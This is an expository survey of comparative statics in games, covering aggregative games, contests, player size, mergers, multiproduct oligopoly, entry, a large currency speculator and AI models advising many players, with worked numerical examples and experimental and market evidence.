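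Suppose the thieves' best reply is x_1 = 6 − 0.5x_2 and the police's is x_2 = 2 + 0.5x_1, so the equilibrium is (4, 4). An increase in the value of the goods at risk raises the thieves' 6 by u and the police's 2 by v. Policing rises by (v + 0.5u)/1.25, which is never negative. Theft changes by (u − 0.5v)/1.25, so it falls if u is less than half of v. If u and v are both 1, the equilibrium moves to (4.4, 5.2). If u is 0 and v is 1, it moves to (3.6, 4.8).

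Monaco and Sabarwal prove the general result for two players whose actions are single numbers and who always have exactly one best reply. The action of the player with complements never falls. Under the new parameter, this player has a best reply to the other player's old action. The other player's action does not fall if and only if the other player's best reply to that response is at least the old action.

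With three players, the same check can give the wrong answer. In Monaco and Sabarwal's example, a criminal with four levels of activity starts at the third, and two police forces start at low enforcement. After the parameter rises, one force would switch to high enforcement if nobody else changed, and the criminal's best reply to that would still be the third level. But the first force's switch leads the second to switch too, and the criminal then drops to the second level. They therefore give a stricter condition for larger games. The analyst works out how far each player with complements might go by assuming that all the other players with complements are at their highest actions. If the players with substitutes would still not cut back, and best replies are continuous, a higher equilibrium exists.

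### When players respond only to a total

In many games with more than two players, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and one summary of all actions, such as the sum. These games are called aggregative. For example, a firm selling a standard product cares how much its rivals produce in total, because the price depends on that total, but not which rival produces it.

Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, showed that order reversal can then work with any number of players. When actions are substitutes, each fixed action of player 1 leaves a game among the other players whose largest and smallest equilibrium totals fall as player 1's action rises. The analyst can therefore treat the other players as a single opponent and reverse the order on their total. A favourable change for player 1 then raises player 1's largest and smallest equilibrium actions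 and lowers the corresponding totals of the others' actions, although an individual rival's action may still rise.

This result requires closed, bounded action sets, suitable continuity, and payoffs that are supermodular in the player's own action and have decreasing differences in own and others' actions. Payoffs can have any curvature, so the result covers firms whose unit costs fall as they grow. But it applies only to a change that affects one player directly and does not show whether the total including player 1 rises.

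Acemoglu and Jensen use different assumptions for the overall total. They find the action by each player that is consistent with a given total Q. If the price is 16 − Q and firm i's unit cost is c_i, the first-order condition is 16 − Q − x_i − c_i = 0, so x_i = 16 − c_i − Q. In equilibrium, these outputs add up to Q.

With three firms and unit costs of 4, this gives 3(12 − Q) = Q, so Q is 9 and each firm produces 3. If firm 1's cost falls to 2, its output rises to 4.5 and Q rises to 9.5, but each rival's output falls to 2.5, which lowers their combined output from 6 to 5.

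In general, the result on the total requires "local solvability" and smooth payoffs for which the first-order condition identifies a best reply. When each action is a single number, a convenient version of local solvability is that the left-hand side of the first-order condition falls as x_i rises with Q held fixed. In the example, the derivative of that side with respect to x_i is −1. This version holds whenever demand slopes down and marginal cost does not fall with output. The result does not require actions to be substitutes, and the change can favour several players at once.

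Total output can fall if this condition fails. Suppose firm 1 has one rival, whose marginal cost falls by 1.2 for each extra unit it makes. The derivative is then −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, and the rival cuts its output by 1.25 for each unit that firm 1 adds. A cost reduction that leads firm 1 to expand therefore reduces total output.

New entrants have similar effects. If a fourth firm with a cost of 4 joins the original three, total output rises from 9 to 9.6, while the original firms' combined output falls from 9 to 7.2. Acemoglu and Jensen find the same pattern in voluntary contributions to a public good, such as a park. If people spend more on private goods as their income rises, contributions are substitutes, and extra government provision reduces what people give.

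Uniqueness can help determine which way an equilibrium moves even when best replies do not rise. Light and Weintraub (2020) use it this way in *Mean Field Equilibrium* for dynamic games with very many players.

### Contests: best replies that rise and then fall

In a contest, players spend effort to win a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 16, each unit of effort costs 1, and a player's chance of winning is their share of total effort. Against a rival's effort of y, a player who chooses x expects to earn 16x/(x + y) − x. The best reply is 4√y − y, which rises from 3 when y is 1 to 4 when y is 4, then falls to 3 when y is 9 and 0 when y is 16. It falls because additional effort brings a smaller return when the rival is already spending a lot.

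No choice of numbers would make the two players' efforts complements for both players at every level of effort. One player always wins, so their chances of winning add up to 1. If more effort by player 2 increases what player 1's effort adds to player 1's chance, then more effort by player 1 must reduce what player 2's effort adds to player 2's chance.

Gama and Rietzke (2019), in *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*, extend Avinash Dixit's 1987 result and identify where best replies change direction in a broad class of contests. When rivals exert more effort, a player who is more likely to win than lose also exerts more, while a player who is more likely to lose exerts less.

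Helping one player can therefore raise or lower the rival's effort, depending on who is ahead. With equal costs, both players in the example choose 4. If player 1's cost per unit falls to 1/3, the equilibrium moves to (9, 3), so player 2 does less. If player 2's cost then also falls to 1/3, the equilibrium moves to (12, 12). Player 1 does more in this case because it was the favourite and had a lead to defend.

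Total effort rises at both steps, from 8 to 12 to 24. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that this holds generally if costs curve upwards at least as strongly as the function that turns effort into chances of winning. They also show that, in simple contests like this one, when a change helps one player, another player's effort rises if it makes up at least half of the total and falls otherwise.

For identical players, Gama and Rietzke do not need to assume smooth payoffs or restrict how costs curve. When all players make the same effort, each is normally more likely to lose than to win, so only the falling part of the best reply matters. A falling curve meets the rising line of equal efforts at most once, so there is at most one symmetric equilibrium. If it exists, each player's effort does not fall when the prize grows and does not rise when more players enter. In the example, each player's effort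 falls from 4 with two players to 3 with four.

A larger prize can nevertheless leave every player worse off. In one of Gama and Rietzke's examples, each additional unit of effort is less burdensome than the last. When the prize doubles from 4 to 8, each player's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0 because both compete so much harder.

### Do stronger players try harder?

In standard contests, stronger players try harder if strength means a lower cost of effort. *Player strength and effort in contests* (Giebe and Gürtler, 2024) reaches a different result by giving all players the same costs and letting strength affect performance directly. Each player's performance is effort plus a random skill that nobody knows in advance, and the best performers receive the prizes.

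Let F be the probability that a player's skill is below a given level, and f the density of skill at that level. Giebe and Gürtler call one player stronger than another if, at every level, f/(1 − F) is no higher for that player and f/F is no lower. Two players choose the same effort even if one is stronger. With three or more, the effect of strength on effort depends on the prizes. In their examples, the players' average skills are 2, 1, 2/3 and, where there is a fourth player, 1/2. Prize values and costs differ between the one-prize contest and the others, so the comparison is within each row.

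| Contest | Strongest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, one prize | 0.148 | 0.133 | 0.107 | – |
| Three players, two equal prizes | 0.195 | 0.308 | 0.339 | – |
| Four players, two equal prizes | 0.180 | 0.278 | 0.312 | 0.301 |

Stronger players always try harder when only the winner gets a prize, and less hard when everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize. Suppose two players, A and B, make equal efforts. With one prize, A's extra effort against the rest of the field helps only if A is ahead of B, which is more likely if A is stronger. When only the last player gets no prize, A is sure of one if ahead of B, so the extra effort helps only if A is behind, which is more likely if A is weaker. With an intermediate number of prizes, both effects operate, and a player of middling strength may try hardest.

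A higher average skill is not enough to make a player stronger under this definition. In another example with one prize, the player with the highest average skill, about 0.52 against 0.5 for the other two, makes the least effort. These results also rank players within one contest, so they do not show how a player's effort would change if that player became stronger, since the others would adjust too.

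### Changes large enough to outweigh any response

*Comparative statics in strategic form games* (Escobar, 2024) drops both complementarity and the requirement that others' actions matter only through a total, and instead requires a large change in payoffs. For smooth payoffs, each player's marginal return to action after the change must exceed their marginal return before it, however much the other players have raised their actions.

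The proof replaces each old best reply with the lowest nondecreasing curve on or above it. Tarski's theorem then gives a fixed point of these curves at or above the old equilibrium. Because the change is large, every new best reply lies on or above its curve. When all players' actions are at or above the fixed point, their new best replies are too. That region therefore contains a new equilibrium if payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave and action sets are convex.

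In games with strategic substitutes, it is enough to compare the new returns with those at the old equilibrium. In the duopoly where both firms produce 4, suppose neither can produce more than 6. A rival could then add at most 2 units, which would lower a firm's marginal return by 2. Escobar's condition therefore holds if both firms' unit costs fall by at least 2. In this simple game, any equal cost cut raises both outputs, so the condition is much stronger than necessary. However, the analyst can check it without working out best replies, and it allows the firms' costs and cost cuts to differ.

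Escobar also applies the result to contests between unequal players. Suppose extra effort always raises a player's chance of winning by at least some minimum rate. If the prize then increases by enough, for every old equilibrium there is a new one in which no player exerts less effort. This may not hold for a small increase, because a player who falls behind may reduce their effort.

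## Size: stakes, influence on others and the number of units controlled

A player can be large because it has more at stake than other players, because its actions affect them more, or because it controls several units that separate players could have run. As with capacity, the effect on the equilibrium depends on which of these grows.

### Higher stakes

Multiplying a player's whole payoff by a positive number, or applying any other increasing function to it, leaves every best reply unchanged. For example, if a firm's sales double at every combination of prices while its cost per unit stays the same, its profit also doubles and its best price does not change.

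Size may instead multiply the benefit of acting but not the cost. Suppose a player's payoff is s·B − C, where B is the benefit, C is the cost and s is the player's stake. Dividing by s gives B − C/s, which has the same best replies, so raising the stake has the same effect as lowering the cost of acting. If higher actions cost more, B − C/s has increasing differences in the player's action and s, so a higher stake cannot lower any player's action in a supermodular game with one equilibrium.

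In the effort game with a_1 = a_2 = 2 and b = 0.5, raising player 1's stake from 1 to 1.5 changes player 1's best reply from 2 + 0.5x_2 to 3 + 0.75x_2. The equilibrium moves from (4, 4) to (7.2, 5.6).

A firm with twice as many customers may therefore keep its price but change its behaviour in other ways. Research that improves the product costs the same however many people buy it, so the larger firm has more reason to pay for it.

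### More influence on other players

Now suppose player 1's effort counts w times in player 2's payoff, so player 2's best reply is 2 + 0.5w·x_1. Player 1's payoff does not contain w, so player 1's best reply is still 2 + 0.5x_2.

If w rises from 1 to 1.5, player 2's best reply to an effort of 4 rises from 4 to 5. Player 1 then has a reason to do more, and the equilibrium moves to (4.8, 5.6). Player 2's effort rises by 1.6. Player 1, the more influential player, raises its effort by 0.8, only in response to player 2's increase.

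The direction in which the equilibrium moves depends on the point from which players measure one another's actions. Suppose player 2 responds to the amount by which x_1 exceeds a norm of 5, with a best reply of 4.5 + 0.5w·(x_1 − 5). When w is 1, this is the same best reply as before. At an effort of 4, player 1 is below the norm, so a larger w lowers player 2's best reply. Raising w to 1.5 moves the equilibrium down to (3.8, 3.6).

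### Shares that sum to one

Influence is often a share of a fixed total, so one player can gain it only if another loses it. Suppose player 3 responds to a weighted average of two other players' actions, with weight w on player 1 and 1 − w on player 2. The best replies are

x_1 = 4 + 0.5x_3, x_2 = 1 + 0.5x_3 and x_3 = 1 + 0.5(w·x_1 + (1 − w)·x_2)

With equal weights, the equilibrium is (5.5, 2.5, 3). If player 1's weight, w, rises to 0.75, all three actions rise, to (5.75, 2.75, 3.5). If player 2's weight rises to 0.75 instead, all three fall, to (5.25, 2.25, 2.5), so player 2 does less after gaining influence. The cross-derivative of player 3's payoff in x_3 and w is 0.5(x_1 − x_2), which is positive only when player 1's action is higher than player 2's.

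Shares of income raise the same difficulty. Suppose two partners produce 4x_1 + 4x_2 + x_1·x_2, player 1 receives a share s of it and player 2 receives the rest, and each bears a cost of half their own effort squared. The best replies are

x_1 = s(4 + x_2) and x_2 = (1 − s)(4 + x_1)

With equal shares, these are the best replies of the original effort game.

| Player 1's share | Player 1's effort | Player 2's effort | Player 1's payoff |
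|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 4.62 | 2.15 | 17.11 |
| 0.9 | 4.35 | 0.84 | 12.47 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

As player 1's share grows, player 1's effort first rises and then falls, because player 2 works less and this makes player 1's effort less productive. With full ownership, player 1 works no harder than with half ownership and earns half as much.

### Controlling several products

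A player may also grow by taking over units that other players used to run. Suppose three products cost nothing to make, and product i sells

10 − p_i + 0.25·(sum of the other two prices)

If each product belongs to a separate firm, the best reply is 5 plus an eighth of the sum of the other two prices, and every firm charges 6.67. If one firm owns products 1 and 2, it also counts the sales that product 2 gains when product 1 becomes more expensive, and vice versa. Its first-order condition, when it charges the same price p for both, is

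10 − 1.5p + 0.25p_3 = 0

If firm 3 kept its price at 6.67, the merged firm would charge 7.78. But firm 3's best reply is 5 + 0.25p, where p is the merged firm's price, so firm 3 raises its price too, and the merged firm then charges slightly more than 7.78.

| | Three separate firms | Products 1 and 2 merge | One firm owns all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of products 1 and 2 | 6.67 | 7.83 | 10 |
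| Price of product 3 | 6.67 | 6.96 | 10 |
| Profit on each of products 1 and 2 | 44.4 | 45.9 | 50 |
| Profit on product 3 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 50 |

A merger changes the list of players, which the theorem on rising equilibria holds fixed. One can still apply the theorem by imagining that each product has its own manager. The managers of products 1 and 2 each maximize their own product's profit plus g times the other's profit. Raising p_1 by one unit adds 0.25p_2 to the profit on product 2, so a higher g makes a higher price more attractive to the first manager, and likewise for the second. The parameter g does not enter firm 3's payoff. The theorem therefore implies that no price falls as g rises from 0 (separate firms) to 1 (a full merger). At g = 0.5, which could describe two firms with some owners in common, the prices are 7.2, 7.2 and 6.8.

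In *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, Deneckere and Davidson (1985) showed that when firms with differentiated products compete on price, mergers of any size are profitable and larger mergers yield higher profits. They attribute this to upward-sloping best replies. When the merged firm raises its prices, outsiders raise theirs too, reinforcing the increase.

When firms choose output, outsiders respond to a merger by producing more, which can make the merger unprofitable. In the earlier output example with a price of 16 − Q and unit costs of 4, three firms each produce 3 and earn 9. If two of them merge, the merged firm and the outsider each produce 4 and earn 16, so the merged firm earns less than the combined 18 that the two firms earned before.

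A firm that grows by cutting its costs pushes prices down, while one that grows by merging pushes them up. In the earlier pricing example, a lower cost for one firm led both firms to charge less. A merger that also saves costs has both effects. In the three-product market, separate firms charge 9.33 when every unit costs 4 to make. After the firms selling products 1 and 2 merge, prices stay at 9.33 only if the merged firm's unit cost falls to 2.22. With a smaller saving, all prices rise.

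### One number for a firm with many products

Real firms sell many products that differ in cost and quality, so it is unclear how to measure their size. Nocke and Schutz (2016), in *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, found that a single number is enough under two standard forms of demand, logit and constant-elasticity.

Take the logit model used earlier, with a price sensitivity of 1. Let H be the sum of k_j·e^(−p_j) over all products, where k_j is a product's appeal, plus 1 for the option of buying nothing. The equilibrium follows in four steps:

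1. If a firm raises one product's price, some of the customers it loses switch to its other products. This adds the same amount to the best markup on every product. The first-order condition is p_j − c_j = 1 + Π, where Π is the firm's profit per potential customer. All its products therefore have the same markup, m.
2. Profit per potential customer is the markup times the firm's market share s. So m = 1 + m·s, which gives m = 1/(1 − s).
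3. Since p_j = c_j + m, the firm's share is s = T·e^(−m)/H, where T is the sum of k_j·e^(−c_j) over its products.
4. For any H, the equations in steps 2 and 3 determine each firm's share, which falls as H rises. Only one value of H makes all the shares, including that of people who buy nothing, add up to 1.

T, which Nocke and Schutz call the firm's type, is what the firm would contribute to H if it sold everything at cost. Two firms with the same type choose the same markup and earn the same profit, even if one sells a single excellent product and the other fifty mediocre ones. The published version, *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly* (2018), extends the result to demand in which products fall into groups of close substitutes.

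Nocke and Schutz also prove that a higher type raises the firm's own markup, market share and profit, lowers those of every rival, and makes consumers better off. They could not derive this from supermodularity, because a firm's profit is not supermodular in its own prices. Vives and Vravosinos note that best replies in the logit model nevertheless rise with rivals' prices.

Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, point out that when a merger changes no product's cost or quality, the merged firm's type is the sum of the original firms' types. This lets us compare a merger with internal growth. Suppose three firms each have a type of 3.79, so that each serves a quarter of potential customers and the remaining quarter buy nothing. Firm 1 can double its type to 7.59 either by cutting its unit costs by 0.69 or by merging with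 firm 2.

| | Before | Firm 1 cuts its costs | Firms 1 and 2 merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's markup | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| Change in firm 1's prices | – | −0.50 | +0.38 |
| Firm 3's markup | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| People who buy nothing | 25% | 21% | 30% |

The cost cut and the merger give Firm 1 the same type, but the merger leaves it with one rival instead of two. Firm 1 could also double its type by adding a duplicate set of products. Its markup would again rise to 1.53, but because its costs would not change, its prices would rise by 0.20, while its rivals' prices would fall by 0.05. The prices move in opposite directions because the new products take customers directly from the rivals.

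A merger avoids harming consumers only if the merged firm's type exceeds the sum of the two original types. In the example, it would need to be 14.8, nearly twice that sum. The firm could reach this by cutting unit costs by 0.67, just enough to offset the rise in its markup from 1.33 to 2. Nocke and Schutz show that the necessary improvement is larger when the merging firms are larger and when the market was less competitive before the merger. Without any improvement, the loss to consumers is roughly proportional to the product of the merging firms' market shares, which regulators measure when they calculate the change in the Herfindahl index (the sum of squared shares).

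The single number depends on a strong assumption about demand, that when a product becomes more expensive, the customers who leave it spread over the alternatives in proportion to those products' market shares. This is unrealistic if, for example, people who give up one luxury car mostly buy another. Under more general demand, Nocke and Schutz find that even a rise in the cost of one product can help consumers, because the firm lowers the prices of its other products.

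### Entry

Entry changes the number of players, but one can treat an entrant as a player who was always in the game and previously had only one possible action, which in a game of effort is zero effort. Entry then adds higher actions to the entrant's set, and if efforts are complements, no incumbent reduces their effort.

In a pricing game, a firm that has not entered is like one whose price is so high that nobody buys. Entry lowers this price, and the incumbents lower theirs in response. If product 3 in the three-product market is not yet available, the effect is the same as if its price were 10 + 0.25(p_1 + p_2), at which it would sell nothing. Substituting this price into the demand for product 1 gives sales of 12.5 − 0.9375p_1 + 0.3125p_2, and separate owners of products 1 and 2 each charge 8. When a third firm enters with product 3, all three charge 6.67.

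Nocke and Schutz prove that in their general model, entry lowers all incumbents' prices and profits in the equilibria with the highest and lowest H. Incumbents may also start selling weak products that they had held back. Before entry, these would mostly have taken customers from the firm's own better products, but with more competitors, more of their customers come from other firms.

An entrant who exerts little effort can reduce the other players' efforts if they respond to an average instead of a total. Suppose players 1 and 2 each have a best reply of 2 plus half the average effort of the others, so their equilibrium is (4, 4). When player 3 joins with a best reply of half the others' average, the equilibrium becomes (3.2, 3.2, 1.6). Now suppose players 1 and 2 respond to the total instead, with a best reply of 2 plus a quarter of the others' combined effort. Their equilibrium is then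 (2.67, 2.67). When player 3 joins with a best reply of a quarter of the others' combined effort, players 1 and 2 increase their efforts, and the new equilibrium is again (3.2, 3.2, 1.6). The games after entry are identical because, with three players, a quarter of the total equals half the average. But in the version with averages, entry also reduces the weight that players 1 and 2 place on each other.

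The number of firms is an outcome when firms decide whether to enter. Vives and Vravosinos review work finding that, in markets where firms choose output, too many firms tend to enter if each newcomer takes business from the others. If the firms already have some owners in common, too few may enter, since these owners lose when a newcomer takes sales from their other firms.

### A large trader among small ones

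During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and the financier George Soros argued in public about the role of large speculators. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) uses a model to study whether one large trader makes a currency attack more likely.

A central bank tries to hold its exchange rate fixed. One large trader controls a fraction λ of the currency that traders could sell, and a continuum of small traders controls the remaining 1 − λ. Selling costs c and pays 1 if the bank gives up the fixed rate, which it does if the fraction sold is at least θ, the strength of the economy. Each trader observes θ with some error, as in other global games.

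Corsetti and colleagues prove that the game is dominance solvable. In its only equilibrium, the large trader attacks if its signal is below one cutoff, and small traders attack if theirs are below another. Earlier proofs for currency attacks relied on all traders being identical.

As the errors shrink toward zero, all the cutoffs approach one critical value of θ, below which the bank gives up. With only small traders, this value is 1 − c. A trader whose signal is exactly at the cutoff considers every fraction of attackers between 0 and 1 equally likely. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and attacking breaks even when that probability equals c.

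If the large trader is much better informed than the small ones, it attacks whenever the attack can succeed with its help. The small traders then need to supply only θ − λ out of their combined 1 − λ. Setting the probability that they do so equal to c gives a critical value of 1 − c + cλ, which rises linearly with the large trader's size, λ.

If the large trader is much worse informed, its size has no effect until λ exceeds c. At the critical value, it attacks with probability 1 − c, and this is also the fraction of small traders who would have attacked in its place. When attacking costs 0.4, the critical values are:

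| Large trader's size, λ | Large trader much better informed | Large trader much worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

A higher critical value means that small traders attack stronger economies than they would without the large trader. For intermediate levels of information, Corsetti and colleagues show that a large trader of any size never lowers the critical value below 1 − c, but they could not rule out that making a fairly small trader slightly larger lowers the value a little. Here, too, size is a share of a fixed total, so a larger λ leaves less for the small traders. When the errors are not tiny, a large trader can lower the chance of collapse in some states of the economy and raise it in others.

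The large trader has much more influence if it moves first and the others can see what it does. If it is much better informed, the small traders ignore their own signals and copy it. The bank then gives up whenever the large trader attacks and θ is below 1. In this case, λ no longer appears in the formulas. If the large trader is much worse informed, only its size matters. With c = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, small traders then attack when θ is below 0.8 if the large trader has attacked, and only when θ is below 0.3 if it has not.

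These results assume that the large trader profits when the currency falls. Corsetti and colleagues note that a pension fund with large investments in the country could prefer no attack, in which case its presence would make attacks less likely.

### Language models that advise many players

A player can also control several units by advising them. In *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026), the players are AI language models, each advising a fixed share of a large population. People meet at random to play a game and follow their model's advice. Each model tries to maximize the total payoff of the people it advises, called its clients.

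If each model advises people in only one role, such as buyers or sellers, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as without the models. A model that advises several roles accounts for how its clients affect one another, as a merged firm does with its products. Shaki and colleagues use three games to show that a larger share can then help, hurt or do both.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If both people cooperate, each gets −2, and if both defect, each gets −4. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. Suppose one model advises 90% of the population and another advises 10%. The large model tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet one another, and the small model tells its clients to defect because they mostly meet those cooperators. On average, the large model's clients get −2.3 and the small model's get −0.4. Similarly, in the three-product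 market, the firm outside the merger earns more per product than the merged firm.

In the second game, three people each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority share a prize of 100. If one of two models advises more than half of each role, its clients do better on average in every equilibrium, because they are more likely to be in the majority.

The third game has ten players. Each picks a number from 1 to 100, and a prize of 100 is shared by everyone whose number exactly four players pick, so two groups of four would split it eight ways. The large model advises five players, the medium model four and the small model one. In the equilibrium that Shaki and colleagues describe, the large model tells four clients to play the same random number and the fifth to play the next number. The medium model gives its four clients one random number, and the small model gives its client another.

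The large and medium models usually each form a winning group and collect 50, but occasional clashes reduce the average total to 49.99 for the large model and 49 for the medium one. The large model's five clients therefore average 9.998 each, while the medium model's four average 12.25. The small model's client gets nothing. Shaki and colleagues conclude that market share has no universal effect in such games.

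Their result is compatible with the theorem on rising equilibria, because neither game meets all of the theorem's conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects instead of cooperating gains 2 if the other cooperates but only 1 if the other defects. One player's cooperation therefore makes cooperation less attractive to the other, which violates increasing differences. The majority game has increasing differences, but everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria, and a larger share favours neither number.

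The ten-role game has no useful order, since its numbers are only labels, and a fifth person who joins a winning group destroys the prize. The models also randomize, and the equilibrium is not unique. For example, the large model's fifth client could play the number three places on instead of the next one. The shares sum to one, so one model's share can grow only if another's shrinks. The theorem predicts how actions change when a parameter rises, whereas 9.998, 12.25 and 0 are the payoffs of three different models in a single game.

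## Laboratory and market evidence, 2004 to 2026

The theorem on rising equilibria predicts behaviour only if players' best replies rise with one another's actions and the players reach an equilibrium. Laboratory experimenters set the payoffs, so they can make the first condition hold and test the second. In a market, researchers see prices or withdrawals but not payoffs, so they first have to work out whether best replies rise with others' actions.

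### An experiment on reaching equilibrium

In 2004, Chen and Gazzale, in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, reported an experiment with a game that they could make more or less supermodular without moving its equilibrium. Player 1 runs a factory whose output x harms player 2. Each player announces a price between 0 and 40. Player 1 pays player 2's price, p_2, as a tax on each unit of output, and player 2 receives player 1's price, p_1, as compensation for each unit. Player 1 then sees p_2 and chooses the output. Both players also pay a penalty if their prices differ. Apart from a fixed payment to player 1, the payoffs are

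24x − x²/80 − p_2·x − α(p_1 − p_2)² for player 1, and

p_1·x − x²/40 − β(p_1 − p_2)² for player 2.

Player 1 cannot change the tax, so player 1's best reply is to match p_2 and avoid the penalty. Player 2's best reply is

p_2 = [960 + (β − 20)·p_1]/(β + 40)

Without a penalty on player 2 (β = 0), player 2's best announcement falls as p_1 rises, because higher compensation makes player 2 want more output, which a lower tax encourages. The penalty gives player 2 a reason to match player 1's announcement. The two effects cancel at β = 20, and the game is supermodular for β ≥ 20. At every β, the only equilibrium is for both players to announce 16, the harm from one more unit of output.

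The 324 participants, students at the University of Michigan, played in 27 sessions of 12 people. Each participant kept the same role for 60 rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The table covers the last 20 rounds of the sessions with α = 20.

| β | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's prices from 15 to 17 | Player 2's prices from 15 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 − 0.5p_1 | 30% | 30% |
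| 18 | 16.6 − 0.03p_1 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 16 | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 12 + 0.25p_1 | 44% | 65% |

Players choosing at random would land in this range 7% of the time. Player 2 announced exactly 16 in 6% of cases when β was 0 and in 32% when it was 40. Raising β from 0 to 18 or 20 significantly increased the share of exact equilibrium prices for both players. Raising it from 18 to 20, across the supermodular threshold, had no significant effect, nor did raising it from 20 to 40.

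The lack of a jump at the threshold is unsurprising, because player 2's best reply is almost flat at 18 and completely flat at 20, where player 2 does best to announce 16 whatever player 1 announces. Still, 42% of player 2's prices fell outside the range, probably because the stakes were small. Being one unit off cost player 2 about 1.4 cents.

Chen and Gazzale also proved that players who continually adjust towards their best replies would reach 16 at any β, including 0. The participants came much closer to 16 when the game was supermodular or nearly supermodular, perhaps because play in supermodular games with one equilibrium also converges under many other learning rules.

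Chen and Gazzale tested whether a larger penalty also drew attention to matching itself by estimating how often player 2 tried to match player 1's expected price. Matching became more common as β rose, but β had no significant further effect once they controlled for the money player 2 would lose by matching. A model in which players respond to expected payoffs also predicted player 2's prices better than one in which they just match.

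Chen and Gazzale used a learning model fitted to the data to simulate play after round 60. By round 500, player 2's prices were between 15 and 17 in 57% of cases when β was 0, 87% when it was 18, 83% when it was 20 and 93% when it was 40. The gap between the games therefore looks lasting, although these figures depend on the learning model.

The equilibrium is 16 in every version, so the experiment tests whether people reach an equilibrium, not whether the equilibrium rises with a parameter. Changing β doesn't move the equilibrium because a higher β raises player 2's return to a higher price only when p_1 is above p_2, and the two prices are equal in equilibrium.

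Uniqueness also seems to matter. Chen and Gazzale describe a 1998 experiment by James Cox and Mark Walker in which pairs of participants acted as firms choosing output, a game that becomes supermodular when the ordering of one firm's output choices is reversed. When the game had a single, stable equilibrium, participants played it after a few periods. When it had an unstable equilibrium in the middle and two others at the limits, they settled on none of the three.

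### How Belgian firms respond to their rivals' prices

Firms in the same industry often raise prices together. They may be responding to one another, or their costs or demand may have risen at the same time. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2019), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices*, separated these explanations with unusually detailed records on Belgian manufacturers from 1995 to 2007. For each firm, they had yearly changes in its prices in Belgium, its costs, the prices of its imported inputs, and the prices of its Belgian and foreign competitors.

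They needed changes in rivals' prices that were unrelated to demand for the firm's own product. For Belgian rivals, they used the cost of the rivals' imported inputs. Firms in one industry buy from different countries, so a price rise abroad may affect one firm but not another. For rivals outside the euro area, they used exchange rates, and for rivals inside it, they used the prices that exporters charged in countries other than Belgium. They isolated changes in the firm's own costs using the prices of its imported inputs.

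The table shows the estimated percentage change in a firm's price when either its own marginal cost or its rivals' average price rises by 1% and the other stays the same.

| | Own cost rises by 1% | Rivals' prices rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Firms with fewer than 100 employees | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Firms with 100 employees or more | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Small firms pass on almost all of a cost increase and appear to ignore their rivals' prices. Large firms, which account for over 60% of manufacturing sales, pass on about half and follow their rivals' prices closely. The estimate of small firms' response to rivals' prices has a standard error of 0.19, so they may still respond modestly. The difference between the groups is clearer when Amiti and colleagues define a large firm as one with more than 2% of its market.

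Amiti and colleagues also checked their estimates by assigning firms to industries at random. The estimated response to these fictitious rivals' prices was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.11, so it was not statistically different from zero.

A standard model of competition explains why larger firms respond more to their rivals' prices. In the model, firms choose output and customers spend a fixed amount on the industry's products. A firm's response to its rivals' prices is G/(1 + G), where G = (ρ − 1)·S, S is the firm's market share, and ρ measures how easily customers switch between products. If ρ is 10, the response is 0.08 for a firm with 1% of the market and 0.47 for one with 10%. A very small firm charges nearly the same markup whatever its rivals do, but a large firm lowers its markup to protect its share when rivals cut prices.

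These are estimates of best replies, and they support the assumption that prices are complements. A flat best reply is enough for the theorem, so the small firms are no obstacle to it. To find out how an equilibrium would move, one has to combine the best replies. Suppose two large firms each have 40% of a market and many small firms share the rest. Let each large firm's price rise by 0.5% for every 1% increase in its own cost and by 0.5% for every 1% increase in its rivals' average price, weighted by market share. Small firms pass on their own costs in full and ignore their rivals. A 10% cost increase then has these effects on prices:

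| Whose cost rises by 10% | Large firm 1 | Large firm 2 | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm 1 | +5.6% | +1.9% | 0 |
| One small firm with 1% of the market | +0.1% | +0.1% | +10% at that firm, 0 at the others |
| All small firms | +2.5% | +2.5% | +10% |
| Every firm | +10% | +10% | +10% |

No price falls in any row, as the theorem requires. A cost change at a large firm spreads to the other large firm, while a change at one small firm hardly spreads. When every firm's cost rises, the large firms' direct response is only 5%, but their responses to other firms' prices bring the total to 10%. Amiti and colleagues prove that an equal cost rise for every firm passes fully into prices when each firm's two responses sum to one, a condition their data do not reject. The equilibria in the table are calculated from best replies, not observed.

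### Withdrawals from mutual funds

Investors in an open-end mutual fund can sell their shares back to the fund at that day's closing price. The fund usually sells assets on later days to pay them, so the investors who stay bear most of the trading costs. An investor who expects others to leave therefore has more reason to leave too. Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2010), in *Payoff complementarities and financial fragility*, calculated from earlier estimates that when investors withdraw 20% of a fund's money in a month, the remaining investors lose about 0.37% of their investment. The loss is larger if the fund holds illiquid assets, such as shares in small companies, which are expensive to sell quickly.

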